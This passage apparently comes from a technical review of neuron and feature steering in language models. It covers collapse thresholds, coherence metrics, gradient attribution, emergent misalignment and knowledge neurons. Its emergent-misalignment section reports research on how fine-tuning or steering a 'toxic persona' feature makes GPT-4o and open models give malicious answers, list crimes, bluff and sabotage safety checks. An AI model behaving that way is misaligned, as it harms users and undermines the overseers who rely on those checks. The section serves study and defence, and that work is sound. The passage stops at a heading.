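Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each model until the text collapsed. The average push at collapse was similar in five Qwen and Llama models, between 1.37 and 1.65, which is an alignment of 0.81 to 0.86. Individual neurons varied more, with a standard deviation of roughly 30% to 37% of the average. In Gemma-3 the average was only 0.31, an alignment of 0.30, which is about where the multiplication and language neurons begin to work in the other models.

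Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to a stream whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. For example, if a stream has one value of 100 and ninety-nine values of 1, a push of length 31 is less than a third of the stream's total length. But if the push falls on the ninety-nine small dimensions, it is about three times their combined length. This explanation fits Gemma, the extreme case, better than it fits the other models. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, also has a concentrated stream, but it collapsed at 1.38, like the sturdier models.

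Gemma-3 also limits how far any one neuron can turn the residual stream, because it normalises the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream. In the four neurons Liu tested this way, no activity level produced an alignment above 0.19. A single neuron might therefore be able to control a Qwen model but not Gemma, even if both models represent the concept in the same way.

The harder test used fifteen new neurons involved in refusals, across five models. Before steering each one, Liu predicted whether it could change the behaviour without breaking the text. The prediction was right for 11 of the 15. Ten of the neurons could do this, so always predicting "yes" would have been right for 10. Someone with a two-in-three chance of being right each time would get at least 11 right about 40% of the time.

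Both Gemma neurons failed, as Liu predicted. Liu expected 12 of the 13 neurons in Qwen and Llama models to work, but three of those 12 failed, and the one expected to fail worked. Liu's predictions were therefore right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Predicting failure for every Gemma neuron and success for all the others would have been right for 12, so the test provides no evidence that the theory can tell a controlling neuron from a useless one within the same model.

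Liu agrees that the verdicts barely beat the baseline and puts more weight on the predicted ceilings, which were off by 0.14 on average. But guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for both Gemma neurons gives the same average error, so the adjustments for individual neurons did not reduce the average error. An error of 0.14 also covers a wide range of pushes, because the alignment curve is so flat near the top. If the predicted ceiling is 0.83, the text might collapse at any push from about 0.95 to about 4.

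The trigger is even harder to predict. Liu assumed almost the same value for all fifteen neurons, but the measured values differed by up to a factor of three. Attempts to infer the trigger from the model's response to gentle pushes failed too, because the model responded hardly more to pushes on controlling neurons than to pushes on random ones in the same layers. The theory is also difficult to refute, because Liu does not count a neuron as evidence against it if the neuron never changes the behaviour at any strength that keeps the text coherent. Expressing a push relative to the stream is still useful. It gives experimenters a sensible range to search and keeps them from dismissing a neuron because one arbitrary strength was too high.

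### When has a text collapsed?

All these ceilings depend on a simple automatic measure, the distinct-bigram ratio:

$$\frac{\text{number of different pairs of adjacent words}}{\text{total number of pairs of adjacent words}}.$$

"The sea is calm and the sea is blue" has eight pairs of adjacent words, six of them distinct, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The word "baseball" repeated forty times has 39 pairs but only one distinct pair, so it scores 1/39, or about 0.03. Liu treats text that scores below 0.30 as collapsed.

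The measure takes little compute and is consistent, but it can miss collapsed text and flag fluent text. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a Chinese text scores 1 even if it repeats one phrase endlessly. For the language neuron, Liu had to count different characters instead. Long texts naturally reuse word pairs, and beyond about 128 tokens the ratio wrongly marked some fluent replies as collapsed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) corrects for length by dividing the number of different sequences by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. This changes almost nothing for word pairs, because there are far more possible pairs than words in any reply.

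A steered model can drift into fluent boilerplate that has nothing to do with the question and still score well on a repetition measure. An LLM judge that reads the question and answer together should catch this. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports both coherence scores from a judge and repetition scores for steered conversations. In four conditions with Llama-3.1-8B, coherence fell to between 23 and 29, while the repetition score was only 0.27 to 0.40. In one condition with a Qwen model, repetition reached 0.74. A repetition threshold that catches the Qwen failure could easily miss the Llama ones.

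Testing a single reply can also miss repetition that builds up over a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the rate of repeated four-token sequences within each reply over a conversation with Llama-3.3-70B. With one steering method, the rate rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn.

The coherence judge in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), like AxBench's, does not assess accuracy, and its rubric allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Text produced by steering Liu's neuron that makes the model declare sums impossible would probably pass that test and the repetition measure too. Liu also found that steered models' fluent replies to harmful requests often contained nothing usable, so fluency does not show that steering has given access to dangerous knowledge.

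### Why gradients can miss a controlling neuron

Pushing every neuron in a model at several strengths takes a lot of compute. A common shortcut is to rank neurons by gradient, which is how much the output would change if a neuron's activity changed by a tiny amount. The ranking often works, but a neuron can be important even when its gradient is close to zero.

Saturation is one reason a ranking based on slopes can miss an important input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output that depends on an input $x$ as $1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the input would look nearly irrelevant in a ranking based on that slope. The usual remedy, which *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses, is integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual value.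 Here the average from 0 to 1 is 0.993, the same as the true change.

Another cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. *AtP* (2024) explains that if these two effects have opposite signs, they can cancel in the gradient and hide the component.

A third cause, which Liu adds, is that some neurons have almost no effect until the push is large. As an illustration, suppose the model's preference for multiplying over adding is $10c^2 - 0.9$, where $c$ is the alignment. At $c = 0$ the slope is zero, so the gradient does not show that the neuron matters, yet raising $c$ above 0.3 switches the model from adding to multiplying. Liu tried to predict real triggers from curves of this kind and could not.

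Gradient rankings also favour neurons with long output vectors, because a small change in their activity moves the residual stream further. For the same reason, a smaller change is enough for these neurons to overwhelm the stream, so the top of the ranking may contain many neurons that easily break the text.

The two harmless neurons fit this account. Ranked by gradient, the multiplication neuron came last in a pool of 61, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent. Liu found such neurons by comparing activity on contrasting prompts and then pushing the candidates. But two chosen examples don't show that gradient rankings are generally misleading. In an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, on Qwen3-4B gradient rankings did worse than comparing activity, but on Llama they did better. Liu also makes no claim about integrated gradients, which might have found both neurons.

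### How word probabilities change with strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a theory of how steering changes the probability of each word. The theory covers difference-in-means vectors, not neurons. It assumes that a concept is a fixed set of words, that each text contains only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly.

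Under these assumptions, steering with strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each word $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. $M(z)$ measures how much more likely the word is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. For example, an invented three-word vocabulary might have $M = 0$ for "table", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "joyful".

| Strength $\alpha$ | "table" | "happy" | "joyful" | Joy words together |
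|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

As the strength increases, "happy" becomes more likely, then less likely as "joyful" replaces it. The total probability of words for joy keeps rising in an S-shaped curve. At the highest strength, the concept is always present, but the model produces almost nothing except "joyful".

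The example also shows how a smooth change in probabilities can look like a sudden switch. If the model always chooses the most likely word, it still writes "table" at strength 2 but writes "joyful" at strength 4. This could explain a sharp trigger like the language neuron's, but not the multiplication neuron's eight-token delay.

The theory also predicts that, for small pushes, the loss on ordinary text rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so halving the strength cuts the damage to a quarter. This is because training has already brought the loss to a minimum, where the curve is flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then go beyond the simplified model and prove that, in real transformers with normalisation, the output depends only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt as the strength grows without limit. This corresponds to an alignment of 1 in Liu's terms.

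In tests of the theory on eleven models and twelve concepts, the loss was U-shaped around zero in every model and levelled off at extreme strengths. Most words rose and fell as predicted. The curves for concept presence were mostly S-shaped, but sometimes punctuation took over and the concept faded.

Other studies report conflicting effects of high strength on concept scores. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a trait's score peaks at low to moderate strengths and then falls. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), the score kept rising. Doubling the strength of a difference-in-means vector in a Pythia model raised the concept grade from 0.50 to 0.82, but cut the combined grade for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times the doubled strength, the combined grade was 0.04, while the concept grade had risen further. The results may differ depending on whether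 the broken text happens to consist of words related to the concept.

### Why a push works on one prompt and fails on another

The trigger and ceiling are properties of a neuron in a particular model, but the prompt matters too. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the immediate effect of a small push on a concept's probability is the product of three factors:

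$$\text{effect} \approx \text{capacity} \times \text{responsiveness} \times \text{alignment}.$$

Capacity is how much the push changes the output at all. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is $p$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.03 when $p$ is 0.1% and 0.30 when $p$ is 10%. Alignment, used here in a different sense from Liu's, is the correlation between the words the push promotes and the words that express the concept.

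The study measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models, using difference-in-means directions, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of the push by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the push could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

The best direction for a concept also changed from one text to another. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. If that is right, no fixed direction, including a neuron's output vector, is the best way to produce a concept in every text. A single neuron could still work well enough, as the language neuron did on every prompt Liu tried.

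While the text remained fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the 2.5% most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the pattern seems to come mainly from the context. The top 2.5% of a 100,000-token vocabulary is still 2,500 tokens, so this limit is fairly loose. But the pattern supports the suspicion that the suicide neurons would look less powerful on a technical question, where words about death start out much less likely.

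These factors can also explain why a direction that detects a concept may be poor at producing it. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. This improved the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared detection and steering at a fixed level of side effects. The best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

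Like a gradient, the three-factor formula describes only the effect of small pushes. The multiplication neuron would probably score close to zero on it, even though a larger push changes the answer on many prompts. A low score therefore suggests that a small push will have little effect, but a single neuron with a low score could still control a harmful concept.

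## Features for malicious characters in GPT-4o and four open models

Researchers studying emergent misalignment found that in several models, one feature was enough to give the model a harmful disposition, so that it behaved badly across many unrelated questions. The experiments with suicide, multiplication and language neurons didn't test for this.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad malicious behaviour that appears after a model is trained on bad examples of a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

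In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad car advice listed crimes. Copies trained on correct answers did not turn malicious.

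Rewarding wrong answers also made OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini misaligned, even though a reward gives a model no text to imitate. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy". A model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. The o3-mini result suggested that training on bad advice may bring out one of these characters, which then behaves badly in other areas too.

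To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the model 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, obviously satirical or a refusal, the researchers sampled another.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues looked for the responsible features with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They chose the base model, the version before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant, because they expected it to contain the relevant characters already.

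They ran the model on the 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and calculated how much each feature's average activity had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned copies and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, or about one in 2,100.

An increase in activity is only a correlation, so the researchers next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength. They then tested the 40 features that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths each. For each feature, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, meaning garbled or off-topic. The final list contains the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

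The researchers limited incoherence because a damaged model can look like a malicious one. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including harmless ones, the misalignment score rose with incoherence. Once they excluded the incoherent versions of the model, misalignment was below 1%. The limit also sets the strength regardless of how much misalignment it produces, which leaves less room for luck than keeping the best of 15 results. Some room for luck remains because the researchers picked the ten features using the same 44 questions on which they reported the features' effects.

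A 10% limit still permits considerable damage to the answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, acknowledges that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly, and that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument". The limit also does not account for the accuracy of the answers.

### The toxic persona feature

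The researchers call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they turned it down in the fine-tuned copies, misalignment fell. According to OpenAI's summary, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

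Several observations support the label. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on offensive material and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. When a jailbreak that involves the model playing an unrestricted character is paired at random with another kind of jailbreak, the feature is more active on the role-play jailbreak 93% of the time.

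The researchers also tested why training on bad advice would activate the toxic persona feature. They steered the original model with this feature and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Training rewards accurate prediction, so training on bad advice will evidently favour the feature.

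The feature could be useful for monitoring. In the main comparison, its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others. Its activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Some extra activity therefore isn't enough to make a model malicious. In the steering experiments, the researchers could push the feature much harder than this.

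### Ten features, several kinds of misbehaviour

The other nine features on the list have less sinister labels. Six concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as satirical bad advice, understatement and scathing reviews. The remaining three concern conflict in fiction, fiction and narration in general, and first-person narrative. The sarcasm features have more similar directions than random features would, but they aren't copies of one feature.

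Wang and colleagues tested whether the ten features had the same effect, using a larger set of 179 prompts that covers different kinds of misbehaviour. They found that each feature produced a different mixture of faults. For example, the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy.

The fine-tuned copies showed their own mixtures of behaviors, none of which matched the mixture for any single feature. Copies trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Copies trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies than those trained on subtly wrong ones, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them.

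One feature is enough to make GPT-4o malicious, but not in the same way that fine-tuning does. As in Claude 3 Sonnet, several features represent the same concept, though in GPT-4o they also have visibly different effects.

### The same test in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned a second copy on good advice in the same field. They then ranked features by the difference between the two copies:

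$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{bad advice}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{good advice}}.$$

Comparing the two copies removes changes that come only from the subject. If a feature for medical vocabulary goes from 1 to 4 in both copies, comparing before and after gives a change of 3, but comparing the copies gives a difference of 0.

The researchers picked 126 features across the four models by reading the labels of the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. They favoured features with labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm, as well as safety-related features that had fallen. Then they steered the well-behaved copies with each feature at several strengths.

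The test had 8 open-ended questions, each answered 30 times, for a total of 240 answers per feature and strength. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For each feature, the researchers report the highest misalignment rate among the strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

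| Model | Features chosen | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.88% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 22.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 24.58% |

The last column comes from the paper's summary. The paper's more detailed results list 27.08% for Llama and 26.67% for Qwen after training on bad security advice, so steering clearly beat fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

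The 62.08% is 149 of 240 answers, and another 23 were incoherent. The feature that produced this rate represents an assistant that has been persuaded into an "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona. The rate is exceptional, since the next best feature in the same model reached only 12.5%. The 25 features that induced misalignment had a median best rate of about 12%, and eight of them stayed below 10%. The other 101 chosen features, about 80% of the total, did not induce misalignment by the paper's count, although their labels had looked promising.

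All 25 are in layers between a third and just over halfway through their models. Arad and colleagues found that features that directly promote particular words tend to be in the late layers. A feature for a character may need to act earlier, so that later layers can compute what such a character would say.

How much a feature's activity rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. Comparing activity can therefore produce a shortlist, but researchers have to steer with each feature to learn which ones matter. Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four Llama features and one of the Qwen features using another selection method, so the results don't depend entirely on how Vetter and colleagues chose features.

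### Random features

Steering a model strongly in any direction might make it produce alarming text. To check, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random features from the same pool of features that had changed most during fine-tuning. This is a stricter comparison than drawing from the whole dictionary, where most features are unrelated to these questions.

| Model | Mean best rate, chosen features | Mean best rate, random features |
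|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The mean would be 0.06% if about seven of the 50 random features produced one misaligned answer each and the rest produced none. The means for the chosen features are also low, because they include the many features that failed. Chosen features were also 8.1 percentage points more likely than random ones to reach a rate of 15%.

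The random features went through the same search over strengths, so any inflation from keeping the best result affects both columns.

This control did not include Gemma 3 27B, the model with the 62.08% result, possibly because testing one feature at one strength took three to five hours on that model. Testing 50 features at a single strength would have taken at least 150 hours. The 28 other features that the researchers chose in Gemma 3 went through the same kind of search and never got above 12.5%, which is some indirect evidence that the 62.08% result isn't a side effect of strong steering in general.

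### Causing misalignment and removing it

Vetter and colleagues also steered the 25 features down in the misaligned copies. The features that induced misalignment most strongly often weren't the best at suppressing it, though one might expect them to be if they drive misalignment. The table gives misalignment rates for some of the features, along with each model's unsteered rate.

| Model and feature | Rate induced in a well-behaved copy | Medical copy after suppression | Legal copy after suppression | Security copy after suppression |
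|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3, unsteered** | – | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| "Evil" assistant | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Lethal force | 12.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| AI in science fiction | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| **Gemma 2, unsteered** | – | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Villainous declarations | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Moralising about gender | 35.0% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
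| **Qwen 2.5, unsteered** | – | 25.4% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Ends justify means | 16.3% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

In Gemma 3, the feature for science fiction about AI was the weakest inducer of the nine but among the best suppressors. Two Gemma 2 features induced misalignment at almost the same rate, but one removed nearly all of it while the other left most of it in the legal copy. One exception to the pattern is Llama's strongest inducer, a feature for propagandistic praise, which was also its best suppressor.

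Turning a feature up tests only whether it can cause misaligned behaviour by itself. Misaligned models may rarely use a strong inducer, or it may be one of several features that can each cause the same behaviour. In either case, suppressing it would achieve little. Something like this may have happened in Qwen, where suppressing the strongest inducer worked well in the medical copy but left most of the misalignment in the legal one.

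Successful suppression is weaker evidence that a feature is necessary than successful ablation would be, because both teams subtracted a fixed vector at every token instead of ablating the feature. If a feature's activity at some token is 0.5 and the researchers subtract 5 units of its direction, only a tenth of the subtraction removes activity that was there. The rest could make the model behave well for reasons unrelated to why it was behaving badly. This probably happened with the science-fiction feature, since turning it up has so little effect. Not every subtraction improves behavior, though. Suppressing a Gemma 3 feature for advice about infidelity lowered the rate only slightly in two copies and raised it in the third.

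Features that became less active during fine-tuning show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had dropped most in GPT-4o. Many of those that best suppressed misalignment relate to giving advice or answering questions. Turning up the feature whose activity had dropped most, which seems to represent the ordinary ChatGPT assistant, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned copy of the model. But turning down many of these features in the original model did little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from those that protect against it.

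The open models also have protective features. Turning up a feature for politely expressed uncertainty cut misalignment in Gemma 2's medical copy from 27.5% to 1.25%. A developer can therefore repair a misaligned model in several ways, which makes it hard to argue that the misalignment was located in any single feature.

A better test of whether the features are necessary is to block them while the model learns the bad behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does this by adding a training penalty when a small set of features moves in the harmful direction. It presents this as a way to reduce emergent misalignment, but also describes a limit when the narrow fine-tuning goes on for a long time. This would make sense if training can eventually produce the same behaviour in another way.

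### How far to trust the misalignment rates

All these rates depend on a short list of questions and a judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. In many studies, the judge's instructions also say that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, which could make the judge more likely to find harm. Vetter and colleagues' test has both weaknesses, and they acknowledge the criticism.

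The 240 answers are much less informative than they appear, because they come from only 8 questions. A feature that made a model answer five of the questions maliciously every time, and the other three never, would score 62.5%, almost exactly the best result in Gemma 3. That rate would be a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave on a new question. OpenAI's set of 44 questions reduces this problem, and its researchers also read samples of the worst answers from each model they called misaligned.

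Small choices in scoring also affect the measured misalignment rate. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers from a model trained on bad legal advice. The rate was 26.87% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.00% when a score of exactly 30 also counted. Judge models tend to give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30. Averaging over the judge's likely scores, instead of using only the most likely one, gave 32.71% under both rules. For another set of answers, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%.

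These problems make it unwise to compare percentages between studies, especially OpenAI's rates, which use a different scale. They affect comparisons within a study less. Vetter and colleagues used the same judge and threshold for the chosen and random features in their control, and changing the threshold is unlikely to close a gap between 4.63% and 0.06%.

Gupta and colleagues also found that harmless training can produce some misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on factual answers with a scatological theme. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after the first and 4.52% after the second. Steering with several of the 25 features produced barely more misalignment than that. But steering with random features is a fairer comparison than fine-tuning, and it produced almost no misalignment.

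There is some evidence that people agree with the judge. Vetter and colleagues cite a study by Afonin and colleagues that used the standard judging set-up and compared it with two human graders. The judge and the humans gave the same verdict, aligned or misaligned, on 91% and 93% of answers. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are harmless. If two graders each call 90% of answers harmless at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

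$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Afonin and colleagues' values were 0.68 and 0.75, which is substantial. However, their graders didn't assess steered answers from these four models, and steering may produce odd text that is harder to judge.

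### A harmful concept or a style

Few of the features on both teams' lists are plainly about harming people. Sarcasm, mockery, fiction and bombast recur. The researchers may have found features for a style of speaking, which may produce harmful content because people who write in that style often say harmful things.

The best evidence for this view comes from another OpenAI follow-up. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, argued that the features whose activity changes most needn't be the ones that cause the behaviour. They took a misaligned model, drew good and bad answers to the same prompts, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad ones. For a feature with direction $d$, the estimate at one token is

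$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big),$$

where $a$ is the model's activation vector, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on that answer. Suppose the activation lies 2 units further along $d$ than average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then $\delta = 0.4$, which means that moving the activation back to its average along $d$ would make the answer less likely, raising its loss by about 0.4. The researchers subtracted the estimate for good answers from the estimate for bad ones and steered with the 100 highest-scoring features. More of these worked than of the 100 features whose activity had changed most. The method still relies on a gradient, so it could miss a feature that acts only when pushed hard.

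The researchers applied the method to two problems, emergent misalignment and inappropriate endorsement of users' beliefs. Turning up one feature, which they call the "provocative" feature, increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. It is active on long, emotionally charged political arguments and makes the model write in a provocative, extreme way. Threatening humanity and agreeing too readily with a user are very different harms, but both are easy to do in an overheated tone.

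Judges and detectors can also mistake style for intent. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, which other researchers had trained to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, on text that was false but not deceptive. Both probes flagged at least 87% of the examples in which the model was sarcastic, played a game of wrong answers, or recited an actor's line. OpenAI's scoring reduces this problem by replacing obviously satirical answers. The GPT-4o-mini rubric has no category for satire, so some of the misalignment that sarcasm features caused in the open models may be jokes. Gemma 3's "evil" assistant also sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical.

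Style does not fully explain the toxic persona feature's effects, because the feature also changed what GPT-4o did. Wang and colleagues gave the model scenarios in which it could remove a safety check to make a system more efficient, and turning up the feature made such sabotage more common.

"Character" is probably a better word for these features than "style" or "harmful concept", because a character has a manner of speaking and also tends to make certain choices. The web pages that activate the features in the open models fit this description. Vetter and colleagues searched a million pages and found that the features for villains and domination were most active on pages about dark fictional figures and coercive control. The sarcasm features were active on pages about many subjects that shared a mocking tone.

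Learning more about villains is not enough to make a model act like one. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the pages that their features responded to, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions. At most 4.58% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32.08% were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini use the same pages as inspiration for new questions and answers in the usual format of a chat assistant. Training on these gave up to 10.42% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, with incoherence below 10%. The same procedure with random pages gave 3.96% misaligned answers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of the assistant instead of creating a new one. Steering with a persona feature could do the same thing more directly.

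If a feature represents a malicious character, it can bring out many harms without representing any of them in particular, and which harms appear depends on the character. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o more willing to sabotage safety checks, but not more likely to bluff when a question required a tool it didn't have. A separate feature for deception made bluffing more likely.

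## Single neurons that recall facts about named people and places

The persona features concern how a model behaves rather than what it knows. To test whether one unit can control knowledge, researchers have mostly used harmless facts, such as whom a president married. The strongest positive result came in April 2026, after a five-year dispute over whether neurons store facts at all. A team found neurons that could each make a model recall facts about one person or place.

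### Knowledge neurons

The dispute began with Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT 27,738 facts to complete, each phrased in several ways, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". For every phrasing, they scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which for a single neuron come to

$$\text{Attr}_j = P(h_j) - P(0),$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's normal activity and $P$ is the probability of the right answer at a given activity. The score is therefore the probability that the model would lose if that neuron alone were at zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact.

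"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This isn't evidence that the model stores each fact in only a few neurons, because the researchers adjusted the selection cut-off until the average was between two and five. The intervention results are more informative. Setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

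A 29% cut lowers a probability of 60% to about 43%, so the right answer may still be the most likely one. Niu and colleagues used the same method to find grammar neurons, and suppressing them changed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests in two other models, where editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

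If a few neurons held a fact, rewording the question should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured what share of a fact's neurons were found for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' cut-off under all three search methods they tried. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but even for the facts above it, the average share was less than 20%.

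Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact hardly affected the other wordings, with a generalisation score of 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to how the question is worded more than to the fact.

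### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Successful editing seemed to be better evidence. A method called ROME changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that a model gives a new answer, for example that the capital of Canada is Rome. Causal tracing helped determine which layer to edit. This involves adding noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restoring the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring the answer back.

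Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most others. It should have been positive if tracing finds where the model stores a fact, because edits should work best there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase a fact.

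Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where someone can override it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the weights it changed. ROME's edits can also be shallow. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

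Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They searched for a minimal path of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. The path averaged about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input embedding. An edit might work at any necessary step, regardless of where the fact is stored. About 80% of the facts also had a second, longer path, but Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models normally use it.

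### Finding a neuron for one entity

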